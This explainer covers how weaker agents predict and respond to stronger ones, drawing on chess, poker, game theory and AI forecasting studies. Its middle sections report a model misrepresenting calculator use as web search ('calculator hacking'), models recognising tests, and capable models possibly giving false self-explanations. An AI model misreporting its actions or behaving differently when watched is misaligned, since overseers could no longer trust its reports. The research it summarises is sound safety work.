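None of these studies measures the *p* of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Models from different families may often act alike because they share tendencies that an agent already knows about, like the two independent players who each cooperate 90 per cent of the time. Knowing those tendencies is enough for a rough forecast, but to treat its own choice as evidence of another's, an agent needs to know how often their choices still agree after allowing for them. An exact copy with the same prompt and no randomness will always make the same choice, but nobody has shown that models from different families still agree often enough to make cooperation the better choice.

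## What can a weaker agent predict about a stronger one?

Imagining oneself in another agent's place is a poor way to predict its actions when it is much more capable. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, describes how an observer becomes less sure of an agent's exact actions but more sure of the outcome as the agent becomes more capable. For example, a club chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but is almost certain of losing. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, but whose editor replied that no one could write that story.

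### The argument from chess

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 chess match. If one of its programmers could predict its move in every position, they could play those moves and be as strong as the program. The programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted every move.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) applies the same reasoning to any system more intelligent than every human. He concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict such a system's actions, even if they know its goals.

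Yampolskiy's proof rules out only perfect prediction. Many moves in chess are easy to guess, such as recapturing a queen when only one piece can do it. Suppose a club player correctly predicts 95 per cent of a grandmaster's moves. Over a 40-move game, the club player will be wrong twice on average, and playing either wrong move could lose the game. If the errors are independent, the club player will predict every move in only about 13 per cent of such games. So a weaker player can predict most of a stronger player's moves and still play much worse. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which repeats the proof, also accepts that predictions can be better than random.

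Predicting a stronger player's move lets an agent play it only if the prediction comes in time. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over a thousand years for a three-minute move. Someone who had that long for each move would play as well as Deep Blue, so the argument still holds. It applies to agents that are weaker with the time and equipment they actually have.

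Outside chess, an agent can sometimes predict an action it can't perform. A nurse who has watched hundreds of operations may know where a surgeon will cut next without being able to make the cut. A weaker agent can therefore predict a stronger one fairly well when the stronger one is better at carrying out actions but not at choosing them.

### Predicting by running a copy

Someone with a copy of Deep Blue could predict all its moves by running the copy, if the copy had the same time and hardware and the program never randomised. That person could also beat grandmasters by playing the copy's moves. Arbital limits the principle to prediction "without machine aid", which excludes this case.

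*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used this method before releasing new language models. The researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used these rates as forecasts for the released model. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

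When the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. For the types that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also covered, the forecasts were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the usual tests. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had hardly changed.

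The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues found that errors this large came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one. If the two had been identical, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

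A copy predicts the original only if both receive the same inputs, which is hard to arrange for an agent that uses tools. The agent's next step may depend on a file or website that has since changed, and letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and other records, a GPT-5.4 judge could no longer tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

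A capable model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work, the model classified as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the records from conventional tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones, so simulation largely avoids this problem.

Rare failures are harder to catch. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results come from a series of similar models and do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model has access to.

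### Surer of the result than of the moves

A weaker player without a copy can still forecast who will win. Chess organisations give each player an Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. The gap between two players' ratings determines the stronger player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Chance of an upset if there are no draws |
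|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 1 in 11 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 in 101 |

The forecast of the result becomes more certain as the gap grows, but the formula does not predict moves. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, describes a weak player trying to predict both Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can only look for the best move, so makes the same guess for both in any given position, but still expects Kasparov to win if the two play each other.

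Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show how much a forecast of moves can leave out. Suppose a weak chess player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but the player expects a much easier game against RandomBlue.

A surprising move also means something different depending on which program plays it. Deep Blue chooses the move it rates highest, so if it plays one that the weak player considered unlikely, the move probably has an advantage that the player missed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it is probably a mistake. A player with unlimited computing power could calculate the likely result from the probabilities of all the moves, but a real player has to rely on a separate belief about how good the opponent is.

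Elo ratings describe a player's strength with a single number, which does not work for the programs that Wang and colleagues trained to beat KataGo. These programs lose to human amateurs, so a rating based on games against amateurs would have given them almost no chance against KataGo. Forecasts based on general ability are least reliable when the weaker side has prepared for one particular opponent.

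### What the forecast of the result depends on

*Belief in Intelligence* also describes a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. To be confident, the passenger has to believe that the friend wants to get there, knows the city and plans well enough to succeed. They don't need to know the route or even where the trip begins.

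If the passenger is unsure of the driver's goal, the driver's skill can make the passenger only so confident of arriving. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the driver wants to reach the airport, and otherwise the driver wants the passenger to miss the flight. Even with a perfect driver, the passenger can be only 90 per cent sure of arriving. Skill also makes a driver who wants the passenger to miss the flight more likely to succeed. Past trips may not reveal the driver's goal, because the same behaviour often fits several goals.

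An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal may still recognise some of its methods. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for, because efficient power is useful for many purposes.

The observer also has to know what actions are possible. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if an observer cannot foresee all its possible strategies. In tic-tac-toe, even a program that plays perfectly can't surprise someone who knows the game, because people can work out all the good moves. But suppose the program could turn its circuits into a radio, connect to the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The observer's list of tic-tac-toe moves would be correct but would not include these actions.

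Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it relies on facts that the observer doesn't know, so that the observer wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one even after seeing it. Someone from the eleventh century might understand cooling a house with river water, but not a drawing of an air conditioner. If they trusted the designer, they could still predict that the house would get cooler, but not that the machine would need electricity or might leak harmful gases. Knowing an agent's goal helps an observer predict the intended result, but helps little in predicting side effects.

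An agent can also be hard to predict without being more capable. It may look for solutions where people don't, as the attackers did when they led KataGo into strange positions. Surprising actions are therefore not enough to show that an agent is more capable, and the observer also has to look at how well they worked.

### Hard to foresee, quick to check

A mathematical result from July 2026 shows how much predicting a solution can differ from checking it. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn one point into another using polynomials, formulas built from sums and products of the coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or squeezes space around each point. If it is never zero, the rule never sends two very close points to the same place. According to the conjecture, the rule then never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart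 they are.

The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this is false in three or more dimensions. The counterexample takes a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) and calculates three new coordinates. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). They are (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The formula for the last coordinate, for example, is

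2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

For the first point this is 0. For the other two it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 and −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0. The other two formulas take slightly longer to check.

Finding the rule was much harder. It consists of three polynomials of degree seven, each with only 120 coefficients to adjust. With polynomials of that degree, the determinant could contain up to 1,299 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. Tao therefore considers it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a rule by brute force.

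In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle. Their entry is dated 20 July, the day Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the rule.

Mathematicians soon found an explanation. Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different starting points lead to the same result. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step of the construction. People could confirm that the rule worked before they understood why, whereas the eleventh-century reader of the air conditioner's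 plans would have no way to test them on paper.

The example also shows that an observer can't always predict success from ability alone. We can expect a much stronger chess player to win because the rules make winning possible, but no amount of ability can produce a counterexample to a true conjecture. Someone who knew Fable's goal and ability could not have been confident that it would succeed without also knowing that the conjecture was false.

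### Can a text predictor continue a mind it has never seen?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict vast amounts of text, most of it written by people, by giving a high probability to the word that comes next. In his GPT-4-era essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that such a model could become more capable than the people who wrote the text.

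Yudkowsky's main point is that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes themselves, such as 8,051, 83, 97. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,051 to predict what follows. Similarly, to predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to work out what the researchers only had to observe and record. Predicting mistakes can also take more skill than making them. An actress who knows exactly which errors a person will make can play that person without being prone to those errors herself.

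Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, agreed that learning to predict people does not limit a model to human-level ability. He asked where a model's useful abilities come from in practice. The model might develop them because they help it predict people, or it might acquire them by copying the reasoning steps that people write down as it learns to predict them.

Christiano suggested asking a model to forecast a news event directly, and then to predict what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step. If the written reasoning leads to a better forecast, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps. He thought AI might transform the world while models still depended on such copying, long before they reached the limit Yudkowsky described.

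Another reply to the essay argues that we can infer little about a model from the difficulty of a task it does imperfectly. In a hypothetical game of rock-paper-scissors, each player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, but a program that trains on this game and wins a third of its rounds has not learned to do that.

These arguments concern what a model could learn, but a user may also prompt it to write as someone more capable than any author in its training data. A pure predictor would continue the text as its most likely author would. A page headed "Diary of a superintelligence" is most likely the work of a novelist, so the best prediction is a novelist's idea of a superintelligence, even though the model might be able to write a better diary.

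In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered prompting a model with the beginning of an outstanding research paper from the future. The more ability the paper seems to require, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it, and the model may then predict what a dangerous AI would write. They therefore thought it safer to ask for work that a talented person could have produced.

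Chess is a simpler test, because the training data can exclude superhuman play. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about what a model would learn from human games alone. One expected it to play like a human, however large it was. Another replied that if each record named the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could reach superhuman strength when told that its side would win.

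In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. The model reached a rating of about 1,500 when it nearly always chose the move it considered most likely. A player rated 500 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.95. Zhang and colleagues called this effect "transcendence" and explained it as a kind of majority vote. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in a position, and the rest are spread evenly over six worse moves. The model learns to give the best move a probability of 40 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent. If it always plays the most likely move, it will find the best move in that position every time, even though most of the players missed it.

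The model played better than the players it was trained on because it left out their individual mistakes, and it did not have to predict what a stronger player would do. If most of the players had made the same mistake, the model would have made it too. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in those players' games.

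Besides predicting text, frontier models now learn by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they may try many approaches before they reply. Later progress therefore doesn't show how far prediction alone can go. Fable's part in the Jacobian result is evidence of what this combination can do, but it doesn't show what a pure text predictor would write if asked for a great mathematician's next paper.

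### Forecasting stronger models from weaker ones

The behaviour of weaker models may help predict what a stronger model will do in the same conditions, even if nobody can work it out by reasoning. Chen, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) for fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning on one narrow fault, such as flattering users who ask for business advice, can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. Chen and colleagues wanted to predict such effects from the training data before anyone trained the model.

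They fine-tuned 17 models on a selection of 32 datasets and looked for 16 kinds of failure, including deception, power-seeking and excessive refusal. For each kind, the model answered 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, and every question had exactly one bad answer. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose bad answers significantly more often than before fine-tuning and the increase was larger than the drift that harmless data caused in the same model.

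The main test covered the five most capable models, trained on datasets that were not used to build the forecasting methods. It had 426 cases, each a combination of model, dataset and possible failure, and the failure emerged in 95 of them. The table shows how well each method ranked the cases. The score is the chance that a method gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

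| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The target model, forecasting itself | 0.45 |
| Three frontier models | 0.57–0.64 |
| The same three, shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| An open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.68 |
| Chen and colleagues' combined method | 0.80 |

The forecasts improved considerably when the forecasters saw how often weaker models had chosen bad answers before and after training on the same dataset. Results from a single weaker model provided most of the improvement, and results from more than about seven added little.

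The target models' forecasts of themselves were slightly worse than guessing. The targets were less capable than the frontier forecasters and the task was hard for all the forecasters, so this may not be a specific failure of self-knowledge. But it fits Blandfort and Pawar's more general finding that other models' behaviour predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's own account did.

The combined method used a simple statistical formula, fitted to the weaker models' results, to estimate the probability of a failure from four pieces of information. Two were how often the failure had emerged in weaker models trained on other datasets and how often the target gave bad answers before training. The other two were ratings from language models that read the dataset and judged how strongly it encouraged the failure in question and misbehaviour in general. The method's average squared error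 was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting 22 per cent, the share of cases in which a failure emerged. It was clearly better than using the overall rate alone, but far from dependable.

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases by risk almost as well (0.785) when it received the same four pieces of information in its prompt, but its probabilities were much less accurate, with an error of 0.206.

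The experiment tests whether results from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. It does not test whether a weaker agent can predict a stronger one, because forecasters such as GPT-5.6 Sol were far more capable than targets such as GPT-4.1. The targets were also only modestly stronger than the weaker models, scoring between about 24 and 37 on a common index of capability, compared with 9 to 23 for the weaker models.

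Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with only a small correction for the model that will be trained on it. Three of the method's four inputs are the same for every target model. Up to 40 per cent of the variation in the training results came from differences in how particular models responded to particular datasets, although some of this was noise. The method is most likely to miss a stronger model reacting to the data in a new way, which is the case developers would most want to foresee.

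The forecasts were of limited use for cleaning training data. All four models tested gave fewer bad answers when trained on data that a classifier had filtered using the forecasts than when trained on the full dataset. But for GPT-4.1, deleting the same number of examples at random worked even better. In long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the filtered data had no clear benefit for GPT-4.1 over the original.

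### Do a stronger model's explanations help?

A weaker agent can also ask the stronger one to explain itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested how much such explanations help when most of the predictors are smaller than the models they predict. A model such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five predictors, including Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini, then guessed how the model would answer for a patient who differed in only one or two respects. They guessed once with the explanation and once without it.

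The explanations eliminated between 11 and 37 per cent of the predictors' errors, depending on which of 18 models they were predicting. But the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 15 per cent of cases with the smallest models and about 7 per cent with frontier models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

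*Would this change your answer?* found no such benefit. Its explanations concerned mistakes and odd behaviour in open-ended conversations instead of answers about tables of patients. Five predictors, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted no better with explanations from Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B than without them. After the researchers trained the two Qwen models to explain themselves, the models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong.

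The contrast suggests that explanations help most with routine decisions that follow a few clear criteria. A weaker agent needs more help predicting unusual behaviour, and the evidence there is less encouraging. The models in both studies also had no evident reason to mislead anyone. A more capable agent with such a reason could write explanations that fit all its past behaviour but are false about what it will do next.

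## How should an agent act when it cannot predict the other?

An agent may study another's record, imagine itself in the other's place and ask for an explanation, and still not know what the other will do. Usually it has to act anyway. It can trust its best model, play a policy that is safe whatever the other does, or choose something in between. It can also try to change the situation, for example by making an agreement.

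### Exploit or play safe?

Suppose Even models Odd as showing heads 80 per cent of the time. If the model is right, showing heads earns Even an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points a round. But Odd may have expected this, and may have shown extra heads early on to encourage it. In that case, Odd will show tails and Even will lose 1 point. Tossing a fair coin earns Even 0 on average whatever Odd does.

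If the model is right with probability *q*, and Odd always shows tails when it is wrong, Even can expect 0.6*q* − (1 − *q*) = 1.6*q* − 1 points from showing heads. This is positive only when *q* is above 0.625. The threshold depends on what Odd does when the model is wrong, which is what Even knows least about. If Odd tossed a fair coin in those cases instead, Even would lose nothing on average in them by showing heads.

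A best response to a model of one opponent often does badly against other opponents. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, built models of seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed a response to each model. Every response beat the program it was computed for. But A60, a weak program that a near-equilibrium player beat easily, won against all six responses computed for other programs. Two of the seven programs differed only in how long their designers' algorithm had run, yet the response computed for one won 30 per cent less against the other than the response computed for that other program did.

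### Hedging against a wrong model

Johanson and colleagues' remedy is the restricted Nash response. They imagine a new version of a familiar program that plays 75 per cent of hands as before and the rest in some unknown way. The designer modifies the game so that the opponent must follow the agent's model of it with probability *p* and can otherwise do whatever hurts the agent most. The agent then plays its part of the modified game's equilibrium. This is ordinary equilibrium play when *p* is 0 and the best response to the model when *p* is 1. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with an equal or better worst case earns more against the model.

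In matching pennies, the method always chooses one of two extremes. Even should toss a coin if *p* is below 0.625 and always show heads if it is above. Poker has many separate decisions, and an agent can exploit some mistakes at little risk, so a response between these extremes can keep much of the gain while avoiding most of the risk. The table shows average winnings per hand in thousandths of a small bet, the fixed bet of the early rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 per hand on this scale.

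| Strategy | Against A60 | Against A80, another weak program | Average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −22 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 41 | 56 |

Johanson and colleagues chose *p* so that an ideal opponent could win only about 100 from the restricted response. This reduced the winnings against A60 by nearly three quarters. They also had a program choose among four responses during a match, based on its results so far. Against two competition programs that were not used in the design, it won more than the near-equilibrium player did when it chose among restricted responses, but it did poorly when it chose among best responses.

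A designer who sets *p* in advance has to guess how good the model will be. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that bases the choice on evidence instead. The program counts an opponent's actions in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, and treats a habit as a weakness only when the counts clearly differ from equilibrium play. It then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data and computes restricted responses for several values of *p*. It calculates the most any opponent could win against each response, and plays only responses that stay within a loss budget set by the user. This check doesn't use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the program's gains but can't push its expected loss over the budget.

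The way an agent hedges matters as much as how much it hedges. Against one opponent, a restricted response with *p* at 0.5 got 46 per cent of the best response's gain and had 6 per cent of its exploitability. Another program used the same model but switched at random between equilibrium play and the full best response. An ideal opponent could have won 2.04 chips a hand from the switching program, compared with 0.15 from Li and Huang's program.

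The guarantee requires an exact calculation of the worst case, which is possible only in small games. Nobody can do it for Go, and researchers found KataGo's weakness only after training programs to attack it. Waiting for firm evidence also takes time, and short matches in a larger version of Leduc hold'em often ended before the program had confirmed a weakness.

### Risking only what the opponent gave away

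An agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without putting its own guaranteed result at risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm had conjectured that this was impossible but later disproved their own conjecture, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The method in Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) depends on gifts, which are moves that leave the opponent worse off even when the agent plays an equilibrium strategy. The agent adds up the value of these gifts and risks no more than the total.

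In matching pennies, Odd cannot give Even a gift, because tossing a fair coin earns Even 0 on average against both of Odd's moves. Suppose Odd can also refuse to show a coin, which gives Even 1 point. If Odd does this once, Even is 1 point above its guaranteed result and can risk that point by showing heads in the next round. If Odd then shows tails, Even loses the point and goes back to tossing a coin. If Odd shows heads, Even gains another point to risk.

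Winning by luck doesn't count as a gift. Suppose Even tosses a coin in the first round, then shows heads in the second if it won and tosses a coin again if it lost. An opponent who predicts this will show tails in the second round. Even then finishes with 0 points if it wins the first round and averages −1 if it loses, for an overall average of −0.5. Tossing a coin in both rounds would have guaranteed an average of 0.

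Ganzfried and Sandholm's method requires at least one exact equilibrium strategy. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so programs that play it have only approximate equilibrium strategies. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against the worst case of whatever strategy the agent already has. This makes the method usable in larger games, but it guarantees only that the agent's worst case, which may already be poor, will not get worse.

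### When the agent cannot name a probability

The approaches above assume that the agent either trusts a model to some degree or prepares for the worst possible opponent. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule, called maxmin expected utility, for an agent that can narrow down the probabilities but not settle on one set of them. The agent works out each action's expected result under every set of probabilities it considers possible, then chooses the action whose lowest expected result is highest.

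Suppose Even knows only that Odd shows heads between 55 and 90 per cent of the time. Showing heads earns at least 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 points a round, which beats the 0 from tossing a coin, so Even shows heads. If the range is 40 to 90 per cent, showing heads could lose 0.2 points a round, so Even should toss a coin. The rule is less cautious than minimax because it uses what Even knows about Odd. Albrecht and Stone describe a program that applies a similar idea to observed play. It considers every model within a set distance of the opponent's action frequencies and responds to the worst of them.

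The rule does not specify how wide the range should be. If the range is wide enough, an agent may turn down almost every opportunity, since some probability in the range makes each one look bad. A reader commenting on *Paranoia*, a 2025 essay on the website LessWrong, criticises worst-case rules in general for having no good setting between full caution and none. One compromise weighs the best outcome against the worst, but it ignores everything in between. The reader also points out that an agent can prepare only for the worst of the moves it has thought of.

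### Why experiments can be ruinous

An agent that doesn't know how another will react could experiment, but a single defection against Grim ends cooperation for good. The loss grows with the length of the game. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma that continues after each round with probability 0.99, and so lasts 100 rounds on average, cooperating with Grim throughout earns an average of 300 points. An agent that defects in the first round gets 5 points, then 1 point in each later round, for an average total of 104.

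The same experiment gains 500 points against Coop, which never retaliates. The gamble is roughly fair if the agent thinks Coop and Grim are equally likely. But few real agents tolerate endless exploitation. If the chance of facing Coop is only 10 per cent, the experiment loses an average of 156 points.

Learning programs often explore by occasionally acting at random. An agent that defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds will trigger Grim's permanent defection in 63 per cent of 100-round games. Thompson sampling, which Leike and colleagues used to get agents out of bad routines, doesn't remove this danger. They prove only that the agent's policy becomes close to the best response from the current round onward. Once Grim is defecting forever, the best response is to defect too, so the theorem still holds for an agent that has permanently lost Grim's cooperation.

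Albrecht and Stone list safe exploration as an open problem. An agent that tests another agent to learn how it will react cannot know beforehand how much harm the test will do, as a researcher usually can in an ordinary experiment, because the harm depends on that reaction. The agent can calculate ahead to estimate whether a test is worthwhile, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds it considers.

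An agent can learn about another more safely by watching it deal with someone else or by testing a copy. Johanson and colleagues got their best models of poker programs by having each program play an opponent that called and raised with equal probability, which led the program into a wide range of situations. They could do this because nothing was at stake in those hands.

### Caution outside zero-sum games

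In a zero-sum game, an opponent helps itself by hurting the agent, so it makes sense to prepare for the worst. In other games, the opponent may have to hurt itself to hurt the agent. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must choose a side. Each scores 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they collide. Against a driver who wants a collision, the best guarantee comes from tossing a coin, which avoids a collision half the time. Real drivers want to pass safely, so the agent does much better by keeping to the side that local people use.

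In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, always defecting guarantees at least 1 point a round, and no policy guarantees more. But if the other agent is playing Grim, a single defection makes it defect in every later round. A cautious agent could therefore reasonably defect to secure the highest guaranteed score, or cooperate to avoid an irreversible loss.

*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that complete safety rules out cooperation in such games, but accepting a small risk can be enough to bring it about. The agent starts with some risk capital, an amount it is willing to lose compared with its guaranteed score, and risks it by cooperating. If the other agent cooperates too, the agent gains more than it risked and can use the surplus to cooperate more.

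Suppose two such agents, each with 0.1 points of risk capital, can see each other's probabilities of cooperating. An agent that cooperates loses at most 1 point compared with the guaranteed score, so each cooperates with probability 0.1 in the first round. Each then expects 1.29 points, which is 0.29 above the guarantee, and its capital grows to 0.39. After the second round the capital is above 1, and both can cooperate every time from then on. If an agent meets a constant defector instead, it loses 0.1 points on average and stops cooperating.

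This gradual approach works with partners that respond to small signs of goodwill. It will almost certainly fail with Grim, which defects permanently once its partner defects, because the agent starts by defecting 90 per cent of the time. Roman and colleagues tested the method only in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates.

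Other methods adapt restricted responses to games that are not zero-sum. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) lets an agent assume that each opponent follows a model with some probability and otherwise pursues its own interest, without supposing that the opponent wants to do harm. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* has the agent set its confidence in a prediction separately from the amount it is willing to lose.

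### Agreements, commitments and open code

Agents whose interests overlap may be able to tell each other their plans instead of predicting them. The two drivers need only a hand signal, because neither gains by lying about which side they will take. Odd has no such reason to tell Even the truth in matching pennies. The prisoner's dilemma lies in between, since both players would like an agreement to cooperate, but each would do better by breaking it. In Anthropic's three-agent experiment, language models agreed to truces during a conflict, though nothing forced them to keep their word.

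A commitment changes the payoffs so that a promise is worth keeping. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma leaves 3 points with a referee and forfeits them by defecting. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 − 3 = −2, while cooperating earns 0. Cooperating is now better either way, so neither player has to predict the other. Any deposit above 2 points would work, but the players need a referee they both trust who can see what each player did.

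Commitments can also backfire. If two drivers racing towards a junction each lock the accelerator to make the other give way, they crash. In matching pennies, a player who publicly commits to heads loses.

Programs can make a kind of commitment that people can't, by letting others read their code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and get 3 points each. If one player switched to a program that defects, the texts would no longer match, so the other program would defect too, leaving both players with 1 point. Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium between the players who choose the programs. But even a single extra space in one copy would make both defect.

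In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied a program that cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, although each one's decision depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can, roughly speaking, prove the statement itself. So both programs find the proof, even if their texts differ.

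Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler design in 2019. In, say, 5 per cent of cases, the program cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another, but the chain ends after about 20 runs on average. The last program cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it. But a program that always defects can exploit this one 5 per cent of the time.

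Reading code is much less helpful with neural networks, because an agent can have all of a network's weights and still be unable to prove what it will do. The agent also needs to know that the code it has read is the code that is running. And revealing code or weights to an opponent is dangerous. KataGo's attackers, for example, used KataGo's own network to predict its moves.

### Stopping to ask a human

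An AI system that can't predict another agent may be able to stop and ask the person it works for. Suppose acting on a model of the other agent earns 1 point if the model is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, while doing nothing earns 0. Asking loses half a point, and the person always knows whether the model is right. If the model is right with probability *q*, acting earns 11*q* − 10 points on average and asking earns *q* − 0.5. Asking is the best choice when *q* is between 0.5 and 0.95. The agent should act without asking when *q* is higher and do nothing when it is lower.

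The agent has to know that it is unsure, because an agent that is almost certain about the other's type, but wrong, will not stop to ask. It also has to ask the right person, unlike Shapira and colleagues' email agent, which consulted an outsider before resetting its account.

The person may not know the answer either, especially if the other agent is more capable than both of them. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in fast traffic. A designer can decide in advance what the agent should do while it waits.

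### When the other may be predicting you

An agent that can't predict another may itself be easy to predict. Habryka (2025) argues in the LessWrong post *Diagonalization* that paranoia can be a sensible response to this. In the extreme case, a stronger agent can easily predict everything a weaker one will do, including how it will react to being predicted. The stronger agent can then treat the weaker one like any other part of its surroundings and choose whatever input leads to the action it wants. Habryka calls this "diagonalizing" against the weaker agent, whose best remaining option is to play minimax.

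Randomness can help a great deal. In matching pennies, even a perfect predictor gains nothing against an agent that tosses a coin in secret. Trying to be unpredictable without a coin helps only partly. Aaronson's key-press program was right about 70 per cent of the time, and a predictor that accurate would win 0.4 points a round on average. In a game like chess, though, an agent can't rely on random moves and has to look for good ones.

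A less powerful adversary has to get information about the agent, use it to make predictions, and find inputs that produce the behaviour it wants. Habryka matches these steps with three responses that the essay *Paranoia* had described. People cut themselves off from information that others could manipulate, remove those they don't trust, or behave unpredictably. A general who suspects that the enemy has turned his spies may ignore their reports. American courts limit the evidence a jury can hear, partly so that lawyers can't mislead it.

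Each response has a drawback. The general also loses the reports of his honest spies, and a purge can remove loyal people and miss clever traitors. *Paranoia* cites the United States government's screening of its employees for disloyalty, which began in 1947. There were real Soviet spies to find, but the search also caught many innocent people.

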